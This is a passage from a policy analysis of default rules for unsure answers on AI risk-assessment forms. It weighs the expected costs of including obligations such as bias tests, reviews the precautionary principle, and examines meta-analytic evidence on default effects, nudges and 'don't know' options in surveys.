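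| Canadian questionnaire | The assessor picks an answer, and the points follow | The assessor, through the choice of answer | Published results |
| US memo M-25-21: uses on the list | The use remains high-impact | The agency, in writing | A written determination for the chief AI officer |

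## When should an unsure answer include the obligation?

Including the obligation by default risks adding one that doesn't apply, while excluding it risks missing one that does, so the better default depends on how likely and how serious each error is. Let p be the probability that the obligation applies, c the cost of meeting it, and h the harm that meeting it prevents if it applies.

An organisation that includes the obligation pays c in every case. If it leaves the obligation out, it loses nothing when the obligation did not apply, but the harm h follows when it did. The expected cost of leaving it out, meaning the average over many similar cases, is p × h. Including the obligation is therefore cheaper when c is less than p × h, which is the same as

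p > c/h.

Suppose the outside bias test would cost the council £20,000 and would prevent £200,000 of harm if the recruitment tool is higher-risk. (These figures and those in the later examples are hypothetical.) The break-even chance is 20,000/200,000, or 10%. If the assessors put the chance at 30%, leaving out the test would result in £60,000 of harm on average, compared with the £20,000 cost of including it.

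At 30%, the tool is probably not higher-risk, so an assessor who picked the likelier answer would drop the test. But the expected harm from dropping it is three times the cost of keeping it. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the harm is exactly twice the cost. Assessors don't need a precise estimate here, because they only have to judge whether the chance is above 10%. Many people who call themselves unsure would say that it is, though appliedAI's list of unclear systems also included a recipe chatbot.

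The figure for h covers only the harm the test would prevent, not all the harm the tool could do. If the test catches half the bias, h falls to £100,000 and the break-even chance rises to 20%.

### Finding out first

The council could also investigate before it decides. Suppose getting the supplier's test report and paying a specialist to read it would cost k = £8,000. The council would then pay for the outside test only if the obligation turned out to apply, so the expected cost is k + pc, or £8,000 + 0.3 × £20,000 = £14,000. That is less than the £20,000 for including the test straight away and much less than the £60,000 for leaving it out.

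Investigating costs less than including the obligation when k is less than (1 − p)c, the average saving from dropping unneeded tests. It costs less than excluding the obligation when k is less than p(h − c). With the council's figures, investigating is the cheapest choice when p is between about 4% and 60%. Below 4% it is cheapest to exclude the obligation, and above 60% it is cheapest to buy the test without investigating.

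This assumes that the investigation always gives the right answer. If it had only a 50% chance of settling the matter, and the council bought the test whenever the investigation failed, the expected cost would be £21,000, slightly more than including the test at once. With these figures, investigating first is cheaper only if the chance of getting an answer is above 57%. The chance is probably that high for a missing test report, but it isn't for a question about what a future head of personnel will do with the tool, so the form still needs a default for doubts that an investigation doesn't settle.

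When the doubt is about what a legal term means, it matters who resolves it. If 50 councils each spent £8,000 on the same question, they would spend £400,000 in total and might reach different answers. A regulator could answer it once for all of them.

### When other people bear the harm

These sums include every cost, no matter who pays it. Suppose a private employer faces the same choice but bears only a fifth of the harm, through complaints, legal claims and a damaged reputation, while the rejected applicants bear the rest. Leaving the test out then costs the employer 0.3 × £40,000 = £12,000. Finding out still costs it £14,000 and including the test £20,000, so leaving it out is now the employer's cheapest choice.

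The employer saves £2,000 by not investigating, while the expected cost to everyone together rises from £14,000 to £60,000. Even an honest employer with perfect estimates of p and h could do this. Its own break-even chance for including the test without investigating is 50%, compared with 10% when everyone's costs are counted. If it bore less than a tenth of the harm, it would lose money by meeting the obligation even when it was certain that the obligation applied. So if a rule lets firms in this position choose the default, a firm that minimises its own costs will choose exclusion. How far real assessors give in to commercial pressure is a separate, empirical question.

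In this example, a fine can close the gap if the employer expects a penalty of more than £2,000 on average for leaving the test out. The employer pays the fine only if the obligation applied (a 30% chance) and the authorities detect that it was missed. If they detect one missed obligation in ten, the fine has to be about £67,000. If they detect one in a hundred, it has to be about £670,000. A public register of exempted systems, like the EU's, could make detection more likely and so reduce the fine needed.

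A firm that chooses its own estimation method can also reach a low rating through what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". Suppose 30 trial uses of a system cause no harm. Dividing the harms by the uses gives an estimated chance of harm per use of zero. A cautious assessor could instead use the top of a 95% confidence range, which is just under 10%. After 300 harmless uses, the first estimate would still be zero, but the cautious one would have fallen to about 1%. A firm that may report zero therefore has a good reason to stop testing, while one that has to report the cautious figure can lower it only by collecting more data.

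The estimated risk also depends on whether it is measured per applicant or per year. If the recruitment tool misreads one application in a thousand, the risk seems small for a single applicant, but the council receives 9,000 applications a year, so at least one misreading is almost certain. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations so that a firm can't pick only the one that suits it.

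### Making the informed party speak

In contract law, a default rule fills a gap that the parties left in their agreement. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, explains that a "penalty default" fills the gap in a way that at least one party would dislike. That party then has a reason to reveal what it knows and agree on a different term. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. Suppose a factory would lose a lot of money if a spare part arrived late, but a court would award it only ordinary damages unless the contract said otherwise. The factory has to tell the carrier how much it could lose, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

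An inclusion default can work in the same way. The employer that bears a fifth of the harm would keep quiet under an exclusion default, because that costs it only £12,000. Under an inclusion default, it must either buy the test for £20,000 or investigate for £14,000. It investigates, which also has the lowest combined cost for everyone. The employer's share of the harm no longer affects the result, because neither option involves a missed obligation.

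This argument for inclusion keeps p, c and h the same and removes the firm's option of doing nothing, so it doesn't depend on any special fear of AI. It also assigns the investigation to whoever can do it most cheaply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers have much better access to information and expertise than regulators do, and that some of what they know is hard to pass on even if the law requires them to share it. If a regulator had to spend £30,000 to learn what the firm could learn for £8,000, the expected cost of investigating would be £36,000, and including the test would be cheaper.

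Leaving out the obligation when a developer is unsure can reward ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the argument that firms may deliberately avoid gathering information if regulators treat their products as safe until someone proves otherwise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress evidence of danger unless the law requires documentation and outsiders examine it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators of high-risk AI demand positive evidence that developers understand their systems and have adequate safeguards, rather than accept a lack of clear evidence of danger.

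Regulators had versions of this idea before AI. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) discusses five examples of penalty defaults in US environmental law. One is California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to disclose exposures to substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. But Boardman notes that major scholars have argued over which legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults.

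The method fails if the party that pays doesn't have the information and can't get it. The council would pay for the bias test, but the supplier holds the report, so the default helps only if the supplier fears losing the sale. The method also fails if the standard of proof is too low. If the approving officer accepts a £1,000 letter of reassurance, the employer will buy the letter, and obligations will again be missed even though the rule looks stricter.

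### Mistakes that stay hidden

Computer file access control provides a precedent for inclusion defaults. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends "fail-safe defaults", under which a user has no access unless the system has a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that the designers of any large system will not have thought carefully about every file, and that refusal is the safer result for the files they neglected.

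They also argue that people are more likely to notice mistakes in a system that requires explicit permission for access. A fault there tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If the system instead lists forbidden users, a fault tends to let the wrong person in, and normal use may never reveal it.

AI obligations have a similar imbalance. An employer that pays for an unneeded bias test has a reason to complain, but an applicant whom an untested tool rejects unfairly may never learn that a tool was involved. The comparison is imperfect, since wrongly refusing someone access to a file delays them by a few minutes, while meeting an unneeded obligation may take months. Employers will also complain about obligations that do apply. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

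The calculation depends on how quickly someone would notice a missed obligation. If the council skips the test, the tool is higher-risk, and the council notices after a tenth of the harm, it suffers £20,000 of harm and must then spend £20,000 on the test. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is £12,000, which is less than the £14,000 for investigating first. If the council notices only after half of the harm, the expected cost is £36,000. An exclusion default can therefore be sensible where errors are visible and people can correct them early. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same strategy in computing as "compromise recording". They compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can get into but not without leaving visible damage. They explain that computer systems rarely rely on this strategy because discovery is hard to guarantee.

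Watching for trouble doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. For such cases, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who don't know how large or likely a harm is buy an "option" to prevent it later. The council could keep every rejected application and delay filling some posts, so that it could reconsider applicants if the tool proved biased. That would be a burden now, but it would make part of the harm reversible.

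The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility can also mean that a loss is different in kind from other losses. Such a loss is harder to put into the formula, because h has to be in the same units as c. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the European Commission concluded when preparing the AI Act that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts do so when they award damages (in one case, €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data), but few people would accept such awards as the full value of a right. An assessor can still ask a rougher question, such as whether preventing the harm is worth at least ten times the cost of the test.

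### Can caution forbid every option?

Sunstein is also a leading critic of the strong precautionary principle, which calls for regulating any plausible danger to people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that this principle forbids every option, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. A country that tests new medicines for longer protects people from dangerous drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have saved them. Regulation can also push people towards something worse. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that costly arsenic limits would make people leave their local water systems and dig wells with even more arsenic.

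A recruitment tool can raise the same problems. If it is fairer than the tired recruiters it would replace, delaying it harms applicants. If the delay lasts months, managers might paste CVs into a general chatbot that nobody has assessed.

These losses belong in c. If waiting for the bias test cost applicants and the council £50,000 in lost benefits, on top of the £20,000 fee, the break-even chance would rise from 10% to 35%. At a 30% chance, leaving the test out (£60,000) would then be cheaper than including it (£70,000). Investigating would cost £29,000 and would still be the best choice if the council could do it without causing the same delay.

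The formula avoids Sunstein's paradox because it compares the risks of both choices, so it can't reject both. His objection applies to a form that includes every obligation at the slightest doubt and ignores the downsides of delay, but not to the weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which he calls sensible. Their only claim is that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate.

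Defenders of the precautionary principle think Sunstein attacked a version of it that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall argues that the objection depends on assuming that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Steel's version rules out a precaution if that same version also counts against it, and selects the one with the smallest drawbacks from those that remain. Both replies bring the principle closer to a comparison of drawbacks. The risks do look unequal for a bias test on a recruitment tool, but they might not for a tool that spots cancers radiologists miss.

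### When nobody can estimate the chance

People who agree on c and h can still disagree about when to include an obligation. Sunstein asks whether people would prefer a certain loss of $20 or a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's average loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80, but he says most people would take the certain loss. The formula counts only the average loss, so a preference for security is a reason to include an obligation even when the chance that it applies is somewhat below break-even.

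In other cases p itself is missing. The encyclopedia describes two rules for choosing without probabilities. "Maximin" picks the option with the least bad worst case. "Minimax regret" compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Applied to the council's original figures, they give different answers:

| Choice | Cost if the obligation applies | Cost if it does not | Largest regret |
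|---|---|---|---|
| Include the test | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Leave it out | £200,000 | £0 | £180,000 |
| Find out first | £28,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |

Maximin favours including the test, since the worst outcome is then a £20,000 bill. Minimax regret favours finding out whether the test is required.

Maximin can require absurd caution because it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use it only under certain conditions, including that the threat is realistic and that the rejected options could have unacceptable results. An AI system that might help someone make a biological weapon could meet those conditions, but a recipe chatbot would not.

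Extreme harms also matter when people do have an estimate. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a classification based only on average harm can give a catastrophe a minimal rating because it is improbable. They read the EU Act as "severity-first", meaning that the severity of a harm is considered before its likelihood. On a form built this way, an assessor could not give a grave harm a low rating just because they didn't know how likely it was.

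### Small firms and crowded queues

A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small company than on a large one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that placing all safety requirements on the specialists who apply AI in particular fields might burden the "little guy" and reduce adoption. Gasiola and colleagues add that measuring risks can be costly, so k, as well as c, is a problem for small firms.

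In the formula, the size of the firm matters less than the number of people its system affects. If a tool scores a tenth as many applicants, the harm might fall to £20,000 while the test still costs £20,000. The test is then never worth including, even if the tool is certainly higher-risk. But a firm with five employees can sell a tool that scores millions of people. If the cost would drive a useful product off the market, c should include the loss to its users. The formula does not determine who should bear the cost, including whether it is fair to make a small firm pay as much as a large one.

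Reviewers' attention is harder to account for, because the formula covers only one case at a time. A reviewer with 100 hours a month can spend ten hours on each of ten cases, but only one hour on each of a hundred. If reviewers become less careful as more cases are flagged, which evidence on overloaded reviewers can help to establish, each review prevents less harm. If h fell from £200,000 to £50,000, the break-even chance would rise from 10% to 40%, and a case with a 30% chance would no longer justify the cost. A default that makes sense for each system separately can therefore be wrong when applied to all of them. Reviewers would also have less time for systems that are plainly dangerous, and no single assessor would see this happening.

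### Different defaults for different obligations

An assessor who is equally unsure about several obligations may still have good reason to treat them differently. Suppose the council is considering three obligations: a notice telling applicants that a tool scores them, the outside bias test, and a full compliance programme with continuous monitoring and a new records system. Investigating would again cost £8,000. The table treats each obligation as a separate decision.

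| Obligation | Cost | Harm prevented if it applies | Break-even chance | Cheapest choice at 5% | Cheapest choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | £500 | £20,000 | 2.5% | Include | Include |
| Outside bias test | £20,000 | £200,000 | 10% | Find out | Find out |
| Full compliance programme | £100,000 | £250,000 | 40% | Leave out | Find out |

A 5% chance that an obligation applies leads to a different answer in each of the three cases. The notice is so cheap that the council would waste money by investigating whether it had to provide one. The full programme is so expensive that a 5% chance of needing it does not quite justify an investigation, although a 30% chance does. If one investigation could settle all three questions, the council would pay the £8,000 only once, which would make investigating more attractive. The council could still put up the notice on the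 first day and remove it later.

Sunstein makes a similar suggestion for weak versions of the precautionary principle. Weak evidence of harm might support only more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. The table follows the same order, except that disclosure can come first when it costs less than research.

A single default for a whole form is therefore too crude, especially if one classification triggers every duty at once. Assessors can reasonably follow the Australian instruction to choose the higher rating even when they have only slight doubt, because doing so adds little burden. An EU provider has more at stake, so it has more reason to ask the service desk or a national authority first.

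## How strong are default effects, and do they hold for professionals?

The calculations so far assumed that assessors follow whichever default applies to them, but in practice they can often opt out. How many do so depends partly on the default effect, which is how much more often people choose an option because it is the default. Researchers have measured this effect mostly in people making choices about their own money, health and shopping.

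### Why people keep the default

Suppose the council's assessor finds "decision support" already entered on the form as the recruitment tool's purpose. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three reasons the assessor might leave it there. Keeping the answer is easier than checking and replacing it (ease). The answer may look like a recommendation from someone who knows the system (endorsement). It may also feel like the existing state of affairs, so that changing it seems like giving something up (endowment). More than one of these can operate at once.

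Jachimowicz and colleagues investigated which causes of default effects matter most. They had two trained coders rate several dozen published experiments on how strongly each was likely to trigger each cause. Defaults had larger effects in experiments that suggested an endorsement or made the default feel like the status quo, but the ease of keeping the default made no detectable difference.

Effort may still matter, because few of the experiments made opting out hard. Real rules sometimes do, as in Chile, where people who didn't want to be organ donors could once tick a box when they renewed their identity cards but later needed a notarised statement. The coders also judged the designs of the experiments, not what participants thought, and the result for endowment was not statistically significant under a stricter method.

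### What happened when a company enrolled its staff

The classic study of defaults, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2000), examined 401(k) enrolment at a large health care and insurance company. A 401(k) is a retirement account that American employees pay into from their wages. Before 1 April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper to join. From that date, the company enrolled all new employees at 3% of pay unless they opted out.

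Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after automatic enrollment began with people hired in the year before, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. In the automatically enrolled group, 86% were saving, compared with 37% of the earlier group. Employees were not randomly assigned to the groups, but the groups were broadly similar. The company had also started letting new staff join the plan sooner, but this made almost no difference in a separate comparison.

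The default also affected how much people saved. About three-quarters of the participants hired under automatic enrolment contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about a tenth of other participants had chosen. Some of them would have saved more without automatic enrolment. Among participants, the average contribution was 4.4% of pay under automatic enrolment and 7.4% without it. Across all employees, counting non-participants as zero, the average rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8% of pay, even though participation more than doubled. A form that preselects "medium" could similarly lower the rating of an assessor who would otherwise have chosen "high".

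Later research found that even the gain in savings shrinks over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before. The estimated average gain was 2.6% of income under the assumptions of early studies, but 0.6% after allowing for what happened later.

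One reason is that employees who were free to choose increased their contributions faster and made up much of the difference. Many people also changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and people who left withdrew 42% of their account balances as cash. Fewer employees accepted the automatic increases than earlier research had suggested. Across 21 companies, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was about 60% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, so the companies in the study may not be typical.

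Both studies are compatible with a strong default effect at the moment of enrolment, but they differ in what they count as success. For a safety obligation, the equivalent of long-run savings is whether someone does the testing properly, rather than whether they leave the box ticked.

### An average of 27 percentage points

Pension enrolment might be an unusually favourable case, so Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people in a meta-analysis. Each result compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83.

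The number d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals differ from one another. If an experiment measured donations to charity and the amounts followed a bell curve, a d of 0.68 would mean that the average person in the opt-out group gave more than about 75% of the people in the opt-in group did. In experiments with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points.

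The results varied widely. In 46 of the 58 comparisons, the default significantly increased the choice it was meant to encourage. In ten it had no statistically significant effect, and in two it significantly reduced that choice. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and seemed to work less well for environmental choices, but the differences between studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues examined explained only a small part of the variation.

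Some defaults have backfired. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the human papillomavirus vaccine. With vaccination as the default, 52% said yes, compared with 75% when they had to opt in. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which fewer patients attended a colonoscopy when the clinic posted them a ready-made appointment than when they had to book for themselves. The same experiment can also produce very different effects in different places. When researchers ran one default study with 11 groups of participants, the effect size d ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

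The 27-point average also excludes forms that require people to choose. In an online experiment described by White and colleagues, participants imagined moving to a new state and decided whether to be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 79% when they had to choose without a default and 42% when the default was not to donate. Almost the whole gap between the two defaults therefore came from the default against donating. If assessors behave similarly, replacing an exclusion default with an inclusion default could make a large difference, but preselecting "yes" on a question they already have to answer could make very little.

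### How much survives a correction for publication bias?

Journals tend to prefer striking results, and researchers often don't write up experiments that found nothing. This publication bias can make averages of published studies too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for it using "trim and fill", which estimates which studies are missing from a lopsided set of results and adds them back. The method added eight studies and raised the average d to 0.80. They found no sign that bias had inflated the default effect, but warned that such checks are less reliable when results vary this much.

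The evidence on nudges in general looks much weaker. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice, but leaves every option open and barely alters the financial incentives. Defaults, reminders and simpler letters are all examples. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average d of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages across several statistical models of publication bias, and the overall average fell to 0.04.

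That number is weak evidence about defaults because it combines them with many other measures. The closest corrected estimate is for nudges that alter the "structure" of a decision. *How well do nudges work* notes that this group includes defaults. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced d for the group from 0.58 to 0.12. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the corrected d was 0.23. Both corrected estimates are very uncertain, and they call the evidence for structure nudges "undecided". They found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information.

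The table shows what these estimates would mean for a yes-or-no choice if half of people would choose the option without the nudge. It uses the same conversion that Jachimowicz and colleagues used for yes-or-no results.

| What the average covers | d, with 95% interval | Share choosing the option with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, uncorrected (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) | 81% (75% to 87%) |
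| Structure nudges, uncorrected | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) | 77% (74% to 81%) |
| Structure nudges, corrected | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 56% (50% to 71%) |
| Structure nudges, corrected, most precise estimates | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) | 61% (50% to 74%) |
| All nudges, uncorrected | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) | 71% (69% to 73%) |
| All nudges, corrected | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 52% (50% to 57%) |

The corrected figures for structure nudges are consistent with defaults having no effect on average and with defaults changing the choices of a fifth of people. The figures also combine defaults with other measures, whose weaker effects could mask a strong effect of defaults.

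Some evidence suggests that defaults have stronger effects than other nudges. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to Mertens's data and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as one of a few exceptions to their pessimism, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues. Trim and fill, one of their corrections, cut the average for all nudges to 0.08, although it had raised the average for defaults. The method is a rough check, but the contrast suggests that publication bias has distorted research on defaults less than research on nudges overall.

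### Trials that nobody could hide

Another way to deal with publication bias is to collect every trial, including the ones that failed. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) did this in *RCTs to Scale* for two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. In 126 randomised trials involving over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people taking the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 papers from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of publication.

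DellaVigna and Linos left out trials that changed a default, so neither average measures the effect of defaults. The nudge units had run only one such trial that otherwise qualified, because institutional constraints largely prevented them from changing defaults. The comparison shows that published averages can be much larger than the effects seen in practice, but we can't apply the same ratio to Jachimowicz and colleagues' 27 points.

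Part of the gap may have other causes. The journal sample contained some poor studies, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, pointed out that one of its largest effects came from a study without a valid control group. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that nudges had smaller effects where few people would have acted without them, and where researchers measured the outcome more broadly. In one trial, COVID-19 vaccination reminders raised vaccinations at the health system that sent them by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. The gain was 1.0 point when vaccinations anywhere in California were counted, and close to zero after eight weeks, because many people had only changed where or when they got vaccinated. *Scaling Nudges* also excluded default changes, but Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in pensions, where much of the early gain later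 disappeared.

### Is there a meaningful average?

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) reject the averages altogether in *Meaningless Means #1*. The largest effect on food choices in Mertens's data, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served some customers bigger portions of pasta, which led them to eat more. The smallest, d = −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Averaging the two would not help predict another nudge's effect. They also doubt Maier and colleagues' correction for bias. The corrected average for nudges about money was zero, with no sign of variation between studies, although the category includes a default for car insurance. They suggest that researchers may leave well-known default effects unstudied because the results would be too obvious to publish.

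Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 reply, questions the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which underlies the near-zero average. Because 91% of the published effects were positive, statistical models built on that assumption implied that many negative results had gone unpublished. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. With a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, Replication Index estimated an average d of 0.37 for the positive results, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a new default, who doesn't know in advance whether it will succeed.

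Other recent reviews report smaller effects. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises an analysis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. After correction, the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the meta-analyses were of low quality, and the analysis found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work. In Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review, preregistered studies had an average d of 0.23, about half of Mertens's figure. These averages also cover many kinds of nudge.

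The dispute leaves the average effect of defaults uncertain, though it is probably above zero and may well be below 27 points. Pension enrolment shows that a default can have a much larger effect when joining takes effort and few people object to being enrolled. For a new form, the particular choice and how hard it is to change the default answer are better guides than any average.

### Do doctors follow defaults too?

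Doctors resemble risk assessors more than pension savers do. They are trained and busy, and they make decisions that affect other people. Their software contains many defaults. An electronic health record can default to the generic version of a drug, fill in the number of tablets, or offer an "order set", a standard list of tests and treatments with some boxes already ticked.

Generic drugs are the clearest example of defaults affecting professionals. Joe and colleagues cite a *JAMA* paper as evidence that defaults have large effects on whether doctors prescribe generics, so training evidently does not make people immune to them. But a doctor who types a familiar brand name may be doing so out of habit and have no objection to the generic, which has the same active ingredient and usually costs less. The right number of painkillers or set of tests depends more on the patient, so a doctor has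 more reason to change a default quantity or untick a test. A risk rating similarly depends on the particular system.

Researchers have also used nudges to encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from their treatment, which takes more work. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a systematic review, found that these nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by 4.17 across 37 studies. If 20% of patients would have had the conversation without a nudge, that would raise the share to about 51%.

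The result in a new hospital is much less certain. The review's prediction interval, a range for what another study might find, runs from 0.37 to 46.74. Starting from 20%, that means anywhere from about 8% to 92% of patients. Excluding two extreme studies lowered the average to 3.30 but still left a range of about 12% to 83%. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. The review covers nudges in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect came from defaults.

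Madrian and Shea's data are rougher evidence about people with more resources. Automatic enrolment raised participation from 13% to 80% in the pay group least likely to save, and from 68% to 95% in the group most likely to save. The default made a large difference even in a group where most people saved without it. But high pay isn't the same as expertise, and these employees were deciding about their own money.

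### What carries over to a risk assessor

Time pressure may lead assessors to keep defaults. White and colleagues ran four experiments in which people decided whether to donate to a charity or service organisation. In the first, 122 people had earned an extra 10 cents. Half would donate it unless they clicked on a smiley face, and the other half would keep it unless they clicked. The default had more effect on people who decided quickly. In later experiments, White and colleagues imposed time limits, some as short as two seconds. Across all four experiments, the default had little or no effect when people had longer to decide.

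An assessor has more than two seconds to answer a question. Two earlier studies, in which people took between about 20 seconds and five minutes, found that decision time made no difference to the default effect. Still, an assessor with dozens of questions may spend only a moment on one that already has an answer. Default effects can also be strong without time pressure, as in Madrian and Shea's study, where employees could change their contributions at any time.

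The effect of repetition depends on what the default requires people to do. Madrian and Shea cite a report that 80% of employees at another company were still contributing the default 3% two years after the company introduced automatic enrolment. But Choi and colleagues found that acceptance fell each time a default would have raised people's contributions. An answer carried over from last year's assessment is like the unchanged 3%, while an obligation that brings new burdens at every review is more like the increases, so assessors may be more likely to opt out of it.

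An assessor may also treat a default as advice from the regulator or head office that wrote the form. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. An engineer who thinks the people who wrote the form don't understand AI might therefore ignore a default that a new project officer accepts.

An assessor may also need to defend an answer to an approving officer, whereas a saver enrolling in a pension doesn't have to explain their choice to anyone. If the officer asks for reasons only when an assessor departs from the default, this should strengthen the default's effect. If assessors must justify every answer, they are more likely to think about the default before accepting it.

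Assessors also often work in teams, whereas the pension studies and White and colleagues' experiments measured decisions by individuals. A colleague might notice that a preselected answer is wrong, or each team member might assume that somebody else has checked it. We can't tell from these studies of individuals which is more common.

The biggest difference may be what the assessor stands to lose. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. Many of the employees in Madrian and Shea's study would have joined the pension plan eventually, so the default mostly sped up a choice they wanted to make. An inclusion default may instead require a team to pay for a test and postpone a launch it has been working towards for months. The pension results probably overstate how often such a team would keep the default, especially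 if its employer loses money by complying.

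## What do "don't know", "skip" and extra work do to the answers?

A rule for unsure answers can only work if assessors admit they are unsure. Whether they do depends partly on which answers the form offers and how much extra work each one creates. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of the public and from medicine.

### Answers that are good enough

Suppose the council's assessor has to state whether the supplier tested the recruitment tool on disabled applicants. Answering carefully means reading the contract, finding the right person at the supplier and waiting for a reply. A tired assessor might instead tick "yes" because the supplier advertises the tool as fair, or "don't know" because it's quick. Survey researchers, following Jon Krosnick, call such shortcuts "satisficing", which means giving an acceptable answer to save the effort of working out a good one. They expect more of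 it when a question is hard or the person has little motivation.

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were most attracted to a "no opinion" option. Offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest, which suggested that many people who chose it had an opinion but hadn't made the effort to express it. Many polling organisations follow the advice to leave the option out.

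*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested that advice online with 4,810 Americans, who gave their views on eight political issues. Everyone could skip questions, but only half had a "don't know" option. People without it skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%), while people with it chose "don't know" or skipped 15% of the time. On the federal estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, 38.5% chose "don't know", so more than a third of the answers in the other group probably came from people who would have chosen it if they could. One participant, who was asked this question twice but had the option only the first time, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

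Some of these people seem to have guessed. Among those who knew least about politics, opinion on the estate tax split almost evenly when there was no "don't know" option. With the option, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. But three of the eight issues did not show this pattern, and the option changed the overall balance of opinion by only about one percentage point on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

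Guesses in opposite directions can cancel out in an opinion poll, but not in a risk assessment, where a single wrong guess may decide whether the council does the bias test. Asking assessors how confident they are would not reliably reveal the guesses. Of the people who gave an opinion on the estate tax, 79% said they were fairly or extremely sure of it.

The new data also give some support to Krosnick's worry. Well-informed people used the "don't know" option too, and the balance of opinion among them hardly changed when they had it, as we would expect if some of them had a view but chose "don't know" to save effort. Offering the option can keep people from guessing, but it can also lead some to stop thinking about the question.

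Risk forms mostly ask about facts, where "don't know" may be more honest. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by Luskin and Bullock, who found that people who gave this answer to factual questions more often lacked the knowledge than avoided the question. But an assessor can usually look for a missing fact, so "don't know" may also mean "I haven't asked". A form can separate these two meanings by requiring the assessor to write down whom they asked and when.

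The default also affects which shortcut an assessor prefers. Under an exclusion default, "don't know" is an easy way to finish because it leaves the obligation out. Under the more cautious inclusion default, "don't know" adds work. This discourages assessors from using it to avoid thinking, but it also gives a hurried assessor a reason to hide their doubt and answer "no".

### Forms that refuse a blank

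Many web forms don't let users continue until they have answered every question. Schnitzer and colleagues' classification tool had no "unsure" option, which similarly pushed doubtful users to choose an answer.

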